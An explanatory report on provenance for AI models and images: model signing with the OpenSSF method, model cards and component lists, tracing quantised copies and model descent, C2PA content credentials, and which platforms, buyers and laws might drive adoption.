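| Original | 0.412, 0.137, 0.905 | 356 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.412, 0.138, 0.905 | 241 |
| Compressed copy, stored as 4, 1, 9 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.9 | 804 |
| Unrelated model | 0.733, 0.268, 0.770 | 361 |

The fine-tuned copy differs from the original by one thousandth in one weight, but their hashes are far apart. The unrelated model happens to have the hash closest to the original's. Real hash functions scramble their input much more thoroughly, so a list of hashes can identify exact copies but cannot group related models.

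### One signature for a whole model

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign the changes they make to a model's files, but few did. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Outsiders could not easily check even those signatures, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024). They had to rely on the website to tell them whether a signature was valid.

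A newer method comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. It released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*), and a specification followed in June. The method signs all of a model's files together, because the weights only partly determine its behaviour. IBM's *granite-4.1-8b*, for example, has four weight files totalling 17.6 gigabytes, and small files that set its configuration and format the user's messages.

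*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes software that calculates a hash for each file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest once. The software stores the result in a separate file, so the model needs no repackaging. For the Granite model, this file is about 11 kilobytes. Checking works much as it does for a signed picture, and fails if somebody has changed one weight or one line of the configuration.

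Publishers can sign models with their own long-term keys or with Sigstore, a free service for signing software. A publisher using Sigstore logs in with an ordinary account and receives a short-lived certificate linking a temporary key to that account, so it has no long-term key that could be stolen. The software signs the model with that key, and Sigstore records the event in a public log, where a company can look for signatures others have made in its name.

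The user still has to know whose signature to expect. IBM tells users to check that the signer of a Granite model was Granite.Preview@ibm.com, confirmed by IBM's own login service. An impostor could sign an altered copy with another address, and the check would pass for a user who entered that address. People who check pictures can rely on C2PA's trust list for much of the decision about which signers to trust, but the OpenSSF specification allows any kind of key and leaves that decision to the user.

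IBM calls model signing an experimental feature that may still change. In 2025 the specification had no working way to record a model's parent. It reserved an optional section for additional facts, and Maruseac and colleagues hoped to later include facts such as training data and model version. Content Credentials, by contrast, already record the earlier version of an edited picture.

### Model cards and component lists

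A signature does not describe the model. Developers do that in a model card, a short document covering the model's purpose, test results and limitations. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2018, and on Hugging Face the card is the main text of the model's page. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls the card "a disclosure, not a verifiable credential", because nothing in it proves that it describes the files beside it.

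A component list gives similar information in machine-readable form. Companies already use such lists to check whether a newly discovered fault affects any program they run. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats, now have fields for AI models, including licences and training datasets. A company could use these fields to find every model trained on a dataset that turned out to be poisoned.

The lists are limited by the information available to fill them. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an open-source tool to generate CycloneDX lists from the Hugging Face pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool gave the lists an average completeness score of 54.31 out of 100. That score overstates how much the lists disclose about the models, because 20 of the 100 points were for fields such as the list's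 own format and serial number, which the tool always fills in. Nearly every list had a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

The tool also explains some of the gaps. It left eleven fields, including intended use, empty in all 97,940 lists, although some publishers had almost certainly stated an intended use. The study does not show how many developers publish their own component lists.

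### How many publishers declare a parent

Hugging Face lets publishers name a model's parent in a field called base_model. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) cites a study of 63,000 models in which 30.2% specified their base model. The table sets that figure beside other recent counts of what publishers declare:

| What the page includes | Share | Models counted |
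|---|---|---|
| A model card | 67.04% | 1.86 million in 2025 (Laufer and colleagues) |
| A base model | 30.2% | 63,000 (cited in *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities*) |
| A training dataset | 39.35% | 97,940 with over 100 downloads, 2026 (Erfan and colleagues) |
| A licence | 73.14% | The same 97,940 |

The table has no row for signatures because nobody appears to have published a count for 2025 or 2026. The 2023 figure of 0.21% is little help because it predates the OpenSSF method.

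A licence label does not guarantee that a model includes the licence text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models that their publishers had labelled with one of three permissive licences. They found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text, which those licences require people to pass on.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that more than 60% of models have no card at all, which contradicts the first row. The difference probably comes from an older count in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024). That paper examined over 800,000 models and found about 290,000 without a card and about 180,000 whose card contained nothing useful about the model's origin, together nearly 60%. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* found that just over 31% had no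 card in March 2025, which supports Laufer and colleagues.

While 30.2% of models name a base model, some of the other 69.8% may have none to name because they were trained from scratch. But the field is optional, Hugging Face does not verify it, and some publishers name the parent only in the card's text. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested two methods on 2,055 derived models whose parents were known. Guessing that the first model name in each card was the parent was right for 54.2% of them. A trained program that used the network of links between models, and not the text, ranked the right parent first for 44.2%.

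In a survey reported by *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 34% of model publishers and 27.4% of model users said the lack of a standard format was an obstacle to tracing a model's origins. To verify a base model, both groups relied mostly on the information on its page and the publisher's reputation, and seldom inspected the files.

### Signed originals and unsigned copies

People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantised (compressed) copy, often made by somebody other than the original developer. The developer's signature can't be used to check the copy because it covers only the original weights, and the copy's data is different. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that proves only who made it. A dishonest maker could alter the model while compressing it and then sign the result.

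A user could check the copy by compressing the signed original again and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether this is possible for the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. The check requires details of the computing environment, such as the compiler settings, but GGUF has no field for them, and none of the 198 repositories examined in August 2026 recorded them. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148.

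The environment matters because computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps one significant digit can get two different answers for 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.02. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22, which rounds to 0.2. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26, which rounds to 0.3. Real processors keep many more digits, but compilers still differ in when they round, and one different digit is enough to change the hash.

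The 0 out of 198 figure measures what publishers disclose. Liu and Tsai chose four repositories with unusually good documentation and tried to rebuild their compressed files. Using only the published details, they reproduced none of the 4-bit files. After working out two missing details, the compiler's rounding setting and the exact recipe for some models, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors and five on Arm processors. They also found one compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse.

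One proposal is that whoever compresses a model should sign a list of the inputs, including the hash of the original model, so that anyone could repeat the compression. This would catch a dishonest compressor, but not a developer who designed the original weights to behave badly after compression, because an honest rebuild would reproduce the same harmful copy.

### Inferring descent from the weights

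If a publisher does not declare a model's parent, investigators can compare its weights with those of other models. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro model with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The layer-to-layer variation in the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's, and the analysis disappeared from the web.

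Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a public tool so that anyone could repeat such comparisons. It samples weights at the same positions in every model, so it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical small model instead of about 15 gigabytes. It then measures how closely the samples agree, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern and 0 means unrelated. Compressing a model changes the file's hash but hardly changes the pattern of its weights. A compressed copy of Mistral's 7B model scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

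The tool picked the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and reported no false matches in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir, who designed both the tool and the test, acknowledge that the test was small. If the true rate of false matches were 2.8%, 107 comparisons would still produce none about one time in twenty. Even a 1% rate would be serious, because the tool compares each model with 37 well-known originals. If the errors were independent, a model unrelated to all of them would have about a 31% chance of at least one false match, which would be a damaging accusation if published.

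The tool cannot detect some kinds of descent. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, and the new weights show no trace of the old ones. A determined copier can also rearrange the weights to defeat most of the comparisons. The tool reported no match for SOLAR, a model that its developers had made by adding layers to an older one.

When a model's weights are secret, outsiders can examine only its output. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared 18 image generators on the same 400 captions. Across 153 pairs, the difference between two generators' pictures had a correlation of 0.46 with their distance in the known family tree, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. Close relatives tended to produce more similar pictures, but the link was too weak to settle a dispute about a particular pair.

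### Hubs, chip makers and buyers

Hugging Face is the obvious candidate for an anchor adopter. Developers created more than 1.1 million models there in 2025. If the site signed each upload automatically, signing would become normal without any effort from publishers, much as hosting companies gave their customers encrypted websites. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, an undated post on the signing project's discussion page, ralphbean wrote that Hugging Face did not have this feature but that the project planned to approach the company about it.

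Google has tried model signing on Kaggle, its website for data scientists. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors uploaded models as usual, and the site signed each one with the author's account identity, checked the signature and displayed the result. Such a signature shows which account uploaded the model. Someone who uploaded a stolen model would also get a valid signature, though the public log would preserve evidence of who had done it.

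The chip maker NVIDIA has gone further in its own catalogue. Since March 2025 it has signed all the models it publishes there and marked them with a "Signed" badge, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA gives Meta's Llama 3.1 as an example. Customers check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate, so it confirms that the copy came from NVIDIA, but they must trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right files from Meta.

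Signing is again more widespread than signature checking. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies sign their models, but that operators still have to set up their own checks for the models their servers download. One Red Hat product includes software that blocks a model from starting unless its signature is valid. Cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models could run the same check on every model they offer. Developers that wanted to sell through a large marketplace would then have a commercial reason to sign, just as clothing makers had one to print barcodes for Kmart.

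A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office tells US federal agencies to obtain items such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy when they buy large language models. A supplier can satisfy such a request with documents alone, but the agency would still need a signature, and somebody to check it, to know that the card belongs to the model it is running.

Disclosure laws also concentrate on descriptions. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on their models and publish a summary of the training content. Most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went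 into training the original. Most of the models on Hugging Face that are derived from others used far less than a third. If the original took three million hours of chip time, a developer could use 900,000 more on fine-tuning without taking on these duties.

California's training-data law, in force since January 2026, covers developers who fine-tune a generative AI system and offer it to the public. They must post a summary of the datasets they used, but the law does not require them to identify the parent model by its hash or to sign the fine-tuned model.

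## Realistic paths to wide adoption of provenance records

Most of the largest AI companies now attach signed records to at least some of the images they generate, and some developers sign their models. How far these practices spread will depend largely on who finds it worthwhile to read the records. The table compares the earlier cases on the points that mattered most.

| Case | Who gained from reading the mark? | Cost of marking one item | Was partial coverage useful? | Did readers refuse unmarked items? | Did anyone gain by forging? |
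|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight-car labels, 1967–77 | Railroads with scanners | A label, then years of cleaning | Little | No | No |
| Grocery barcodes, 1974–84 | Shops | Almost nothing after one redesign | Somewhat | No | Hardly |
| Clothing barcodes, 1983–92 | Chains that restocked by size | A printed label | Yes, line by line | Some chains required them | Hardly |
| Walmart's case tags, 2003–09 | Walmart | About 49 cents | Yes, for tagged goods | No | No |
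| Clothing radio tags, since 2009 | Shops | A chip in the price label | Yes, by department | Yes, at Walmart | Hardly |
| American device codes, since 2014 | Patients and regulators more than hospitals | A printed code | Yes, for each recorded implant | No | Hardly |
| European medicine codes, since 2019 | Patients | A unique code and a database entry | Little | Yes, by law | Yes |
| Website certificates, since 2015 | Visitors | Nothing | Yes, for each connection | Browsers warned users | Yes |
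| Email authentication, since 2012 | Mailbox companies and recipients | Nothing after setup | Yes, for each domain | Yes, from 2024 | Yes |
| Signed phone calls, since 2021 | People who answer calls | Little, except on old networks | Somewhat | No | Yes |
| Content Credentials, since 2022 | Newsrooms and viewers more than platforms | Almost nothing in software, more in cameras | Only for vouching | No | Yes |
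| Signed AI models, since 2025 | Companies that run the models | Almost nothing | Yes, for each model | Rarely | Yes |

Some of these answers are judgements, and a dozen well-known cases cannot prove a rule. But the cases suggest that cheap marking is not enough for wide adoption. Signing a phone call costs most carriers little, yet more than half of American calls still arrive unsigned.

Impostors profit from fake bank websites, emails and medicines, whereas nobody made money by putting a false number on a freight car. Marking spread quickly once browsers warned about unmarked websites, mailbox companies rejected unmarked emails, and pharmacies refused unmarked medicines. Phone companies cannot reject unmarked calls without blocking a great many honest callers.

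Content Credentials have more in common with the digital signatures on phone calls than with barcodes. Signing takes little effort, but the signature is often lost in transit, and a platform that rejected unsigned pictures today would have to reject nearly all pictures.

### Where the barcode comparison fails

Supermarkets bought scanners to save on wages, but a social platform may lose money by reading a credential and showing an "AI-generated" label. *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study* (Rijo, 2026) reports a finding from New York University's business school that telling people an advertisement used generative AI cut clicks on it by 31.5%. If a platform earns a dollar per click, a drop of that size would cost it $3,150 on an advertisement that would otherwise get 10,000 clicks.

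The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the online advertising industry's trade body, cites this figure to argue against labelling everything, so the IAB had a reason to choose it. In a survey that Rijo also reports, 73% of younger consumers said that knowing an advertisement was made with AI would make them more likely to buy or would make no difference. Clicks are better evidence than people's predictions of their own behaviour, but neither result covers ordinary posts.

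News agencies and insurers, as well as platforms, could read provenance records. A news agency that distributes a fake picture damages its reputation with the newspapers that pay for its service, and an insurer that accepts one may pay a false claim. Both can profit from checking, as shops did.

The barcode comparison also fails when the mark is missing. By 1980 a cashier knew that a packet without a barcode was unusual, but a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing credential because most pictures lack one. IPTC's software found credentials in only 0.22% of the website images it collected in July 2026.

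A missing credential can still be informative in a closed channel where everybody is supposed to sign. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency receives 500 pictures a day from its own photographers and 98% are signed. An editor can phone the photographers about the other ten. If a platform received 100 million pictures a day and 0.22% had credentials, it would have 99.78 million left to check.

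Shops also leave packaging intact, whereas platforms shrink and convert files, which often destroys the credentials. A watermark can link the altered copy back to its record. CEPIC's *AFP successfully tests a new technology to verify the authenticity* describes how the news agency AFP tried this during the 2024 American elections. A prototype Nikon camera signed each photograph, and AFP stored the original on a secure server. Staff then edited a copy and added an invisible watermark before sending it to customers.

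AFP controlled every step up to delivery, so its trial was easier than signing pictures from strangers. Most phone photographs lack such a watermark, so this remedy cannot help them.

Advocates also reply that open standards start slowly. The Content Authenticity Initiative argued at the end of 2025 that broad collaboration takes longer than ordinary product development but does more than anything else to achieve adoption. The history of barcodes partly supports this. Few shops were scanning barcodes five years after the grocery industry chose its symbol, and C2PA published version 1.0 of its specification almost five years ago.

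But manufacturers had by then marked most of what a supermarket sold, so each new scanner had plenty to read. AI-generated pictures are in a similar position, because the largest generators sign many of them and the platforms lag behind. This isn't true of camera pictures, since IPTC's software found none signed by a camera maker. The advocates' argument is therefore stronger for AI labels than for proof that a photograph is real. 小寺 reports that such proof is becoming C2PA's main purpose, as AI video gets harder to tell from genuine footage. Freight-car labels also started slowly, and after ten years the railroads voted to abandon them.

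### Who could move first

| Path | Possible anchor adopter | First measurable sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms act on credentials | Meta or YouTube | Instagram labels at least 67% of AI posts in a repeat of Indicator's audit, up from 14% |
| Phones sign by default | Samsung or Apple, after Google | IPTC's software finds phone signatures on news sites |
| Picture buyers require credentials | AFP, Getty Images or Adobe Stock | A contributor contract that excludes unsigned files |
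| Publishers check advertisements | Google's advertising business | Published counts of advertisements rejected for missing records |
| Insurers require signed photographs | A large motor or home insurer | A public claims rule that accepts any C2PA camera |
| Laws bind platforms | California | Better audit results for accounts in California |
| Hubs sign models | Hugging Face | Most new uploads have a valid signature |
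| Clouds check models | Amazon, Microsoft or Google | A marketplace refuses an unsigned model |
| Governments buy signed models | US federal agencies | A contract that makes a valid signature a condition of delivery |

A platform could keep the manifest in the file and let users download it, as Young and colleagues recommend, without risking any clicks. Without a legal duty, the main incentive is to avoid embarrassment over the next audit, and that incentive has been too weak so far. Audits also need to cover different devices, because Indicator found that the device used for uploading affected the result, so a platform might fix one upload route and leave another broken.

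Phone makers have more freedom, since each controls its own camera, signing key and photo app. The Content Authenticity Initiative points out that Google's Pixel 10 brought credentials to millions of people. Apple evidently expects proof of authenticity to help sell phones, but that incentive does not favour a shared format, because a maker can advertise a private one just as well.

If only some phone makers adopted credentials, a missing one would also be hard to interpret. In the earlier example of 1,000 pictures, suppose phones took 90% of the honest ones. If half of the phone pictures were signed, only 17% of the unsigned pictures would be deceptive, compared with more than half if all the phone pictures were signed. This assumes that every credential survives until someone looks at the picture, which is far from true today. Default signing would also include cheap phones without secure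 chips. Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools distinguish signatures by how secure the device is. If a tool showed the same tick for every phone, a forger would only need to break into the least secure model.

### What trade buyers already ask for

Kmart could make clothing suppliers print barcodes because the suppliers needed its orders. Newspapers and picture libraries have similar power over photographers, but their best-known rules on AI restrict how pictures are made and do not require signed provenance records.

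Getty Images refuses creative files made or modified with generative AI models, though it allows limited retouching with AI tools. Adobe Stock accepts AI-generated pictures if the contributor ticks a box declaring them. Under its *Generative AI content guidelines*, Adobe may remove content or close accounts if contributors break its rules. Both libraries depend heavily on contributors' honesty. A credential could expose some false declarations. For example, software could stop an upload if the manifest named an AI generator but the contributor had left the box empty.

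Such a check would need to allow for legitimate edits. Adobe Stock does not require the declaration when a contributor uses AI to extend a background, but Photoshop may write an AI label into the file for the same edit.

In November 2026 The New York Times told its freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 2027 on its assignments. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) explains that the newspaper feared the program's AI features would mark photographs as AI-generated without the photographer noticing. Photoshop adds these labels in C2PA's format whenever someone uses what Adobe calls a qualifying generative tool, and users cannot turn them off. Adobe says laws in California and the European Union require them. The Times allows only minimal colour adjustments, so an AI label on one of its photographs could mislead readers about a real event.

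The Times' rule discourages marking, because a large buyer is telling its suppliers to avoid software that marks files. The rule may not keep labels out, since Adobe began adding C2PA data to its programs in August and generative tools in the previous version of Photoshop may also write them. Young and colleagues recommend showing which parts of a picture were edited, which would address the newspaper's concern better than a ban. An editor could then see that a photographer had removed a speck of dust from the sky and keep using the photograph.

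Other news organisations have begun to sign their own work. According to IPTC's *News organisations gather in Paris to collaborate on securing media provenance*, AFP's chief executive, Fabrice Fries, said in April 2025 that the agency was committed to letting newsrooms and the public inspect the provenance of its pictures. IPTC also reports that France Télévisions has started signing its daily news broadcasts. The British government's communications service said in *Content Credentials*, an October 2026 post, that it was trialling the credentials on some of its content.

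These are voluntary decisions by the organisations that publish the content, and they place no duty on suppliers. An agency that wanted to refuse unsigned pictures would first need every program between the camera and the newsroom to keep the record. As of February 2026, Photo Mechanic, which press photographers have relied on for decades, was only planning to support the standard, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026).

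Agencies still have an incentive to adopt provenance records. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026), in *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem*, argue that provenance makes content easier to defend but cannot by itself make the public believe it. An agency can benefit anyway, because it mainly has to convince the editors who buy its pictures.

A buyer mandate can also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. In an August 2026 Techdirt article, Masnick describes a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. Later she films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. If the software writes her personal details into her files, the footage could identify her. A buyer could reduce this risk by accepting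 credentials that identify the device or program but not the person.

### Advertisers and insurers

Advertising has the most detailed plan for using credentials. In January, IAB (2026) recommended that advertisers attach Content Credentials to work that involves AI, with fields recording whether the advertisement needs a visible label and whether it has one. A publisher's software could then catch an advertisement missing a label it needs. According to AdExchanger's *IAB's new AI regulations give advertisers a starting point*, the IAB suggests that publishers and platforms flag advertisements without the recommended disclosures or metadata so that advertisers can correct them, which comes close to refusing unmarked items.

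The framework is voluntary, and the IAB cannot enforce it. Advertisers decide whether their own advertisements need labels, and an advertiser that expects a label to reduce its clicks by nearly a third has good reason to decide that its advertisement doesn't need one.

Few advertisers seem to disclose AI use voluntarily. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports a study of Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The study flagged one file in eleven as containing AI media, and only two of those 3,379 files disclosed it. Detectors make mistakes, and many uses of AI need no label, but even if nine-tenths of the flagged files were errors or exempt, two disclosures among the remaining 338 would be less than 1%.

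Law and the large advertising platforms may push adoption harder. Some advertisements now need a visible AI label in the European Union, India, China and New York (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*). In July 2026 Google added an AI label setting to five advertising products and confirmed that advertisers are responsible for using it. Google could become an anchor adopter by checking that setting against the credential in the advertisement's file. Publishers and advertising platforms already review many advertisements before running them, so they have a chance to make this check that platforms lack with ordinary posts.

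The IAB's January framework set a 12-month timeline for companies to scale up automated systems, and the August version extends it to 24 months. The August version also conflicts with European law in places. For example, the IAB's rules allow an advertiser to use an authorised copy of a celebrity's voice without a label, but EU law does not. A field that records only whether an advertisement needs a label is therefore too simple for a campaign that runs in both New York and Paris.

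Insurers have the clearest financial reason to check pictures. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer pays $1,500 on each of 100,000 claims with photographs every year. If 1% of those claims rely on fake photographs, it loses $1.5 million a year. The insurer could ask customers to take signed photographs and send an assessor to anyone who could not. It can insist on this more easily than a platform can, because a customer who wants a payment will usually accept some inconvenience.

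Insurers do not appear to require Content Credentials yet. An insurer could instead build an app with its own private format, which would help it check claims but would not help anyone else check pictures. Insurers would help C2PA spread only if they accepted photographs from any camera on the C2PA trust list.

### Laws and the order of steps

California's duty on platforms, which begins in January 2027, could change incentives more than any voluntary path because it applies to every large platform at once. One threat to it is federal opposition to state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 called for challenges to state AI laws that conflict with a uniform national policy, and the Justice Department began challenging some of those laws in court in April 2026. As of August, according to Rijo, Congress had passed no law overriding the states.

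Another problem is that the law covers provenance data that follow any widely adopted specification, which Young and colleagues warn could include ordinary unsigned metadata. A forger could write a camera's name and a date into an AI-generated picture, and a platform that displayed every record might show that claim beside signed ones. The law calls for platforms to disclose data that reliably indicate a picture's origin, so they should be allowed to omit the unsigned claim or mark it clearly as unverified.

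California also requires generator companies to make their marks permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Young and colleagues consider this beyond current technology, because recent attacks have removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the picture. They recommend that lawmakers require what companies can already do, explain its limits to the public, and raise the requirements as the methods improve.

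Under that approach, platforms would begin by keeping manifests, which they can already do. They could add clear and consistent displays after researchers had tested how people understand them. Rules that depend on watermarks surviving a determined attacker would have to wait. This order would avoid some of the trouble U.S. drug regulators had when they set deadlines for data exchange before pharmacies had working systems.

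Each postponed duty also gives companies a reason to delay investing, as small pharmacies did. Lawmakers could reduce the risk of delay by setting the next requirement in advance and tying it to a published test.

An audit in 2027 could measure the effect of California's law by posting the same files from accounts inside and outside the state. If labels improved only for Californians, the law would be working but not leading to wider adoption. If they improved everywhere, platforms would probably have decided that running one system was cheaper than running a separate one for California.

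### Hubs, clouds and public buyers

Cloud marketplaces look like the best place to start using provenance records for AI models, because a cloud company needs to check each model only once, when adding it to the catalogue. The check also helps the company avoid serving customers a tampered file. But the company often receives models directly from developers it knows, so checking a signature may add little. Checks would be more valuable for models that customers bring from elsewhere.

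Hugging Face hosts files from many publishers its users have never heard of, so those users have more to gain from signatures. Automatic signing would show only which account uploaded a file, but Hugging Face could also compress models itself and sign a record linking each compressed copy to the original. Users could then trace the copies they run back to the originals, provided they trusted Hugging Face to convert them properly.

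A public agency that wanted more than documents would have to require signatures and set its computers to reject any model whose signature failed verification. It would then both require signatures and read them, unlike Kmart with its carton labels. A supplier that signed files for the government would have little reason to keep unsigned versions for other customers, because supplying signed files to everyone would add almost no cost.

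### Several schemes at once

C2PA's manifests, Apple's reference images and proprietary watermarks such as Google's SynthID will probably coexist for years. Retail used separate American and European product numbers for almost thirty years, largely because European scanners could read both. Provenance could also work with several formats if the same software read them all.

Signatures are the easier kind to combine. A program can check a C2PA manifest and an Apple signature one after the other, and neither check is likely to accept a random file by mistake. A newspaper could also connect the two systems by having its software check Apple's signature on a reference image, then name that image as the parent in the Content Credential for the published version. Readers would have to trust that the newspaper made the check, as they already trust editing programs.

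Apple's original negative may not be available if somebody disputes the picture later. According to Gregory, the phone moves the negative to the deleted photos once Apple's servers have developed it, and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it. Most later checks would therefore depend on the processed copy that Apple signed.

Watermarks are harder to combine, because their detectors estimate a likelihood and can be wrong. Suppose a checking service runs ten companies' detectors, and each wrongly flags 1% of unmarked pictures. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one detector flags an unmarked picture is:

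1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Companies also have reason to restrict access to their detectors, so a journalist might need permission from several of them to check one picture.

The most useful way to combine watermarks with signed manifests is to have the watermark carry a number that identifies a manifest, and to rely on the manifest's signature to verify the provenance record. If a detector wrongly found a number in an unmarked picture, the number would usually match no stored manifest, and the software would report nothing. This works only where companies store the manifests and agree on how to find them.

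Google is in the best position to supply a common reader for provenance records. It makes Chrome and SynthID, and plans to let Chrome read Content Credentials. If Chrome also accepted Apple's signatures, most people could check pictures with either kind of record without choosing a tool. Google would then have much the same power over those who sign pictures as it has over website certificate authorities.
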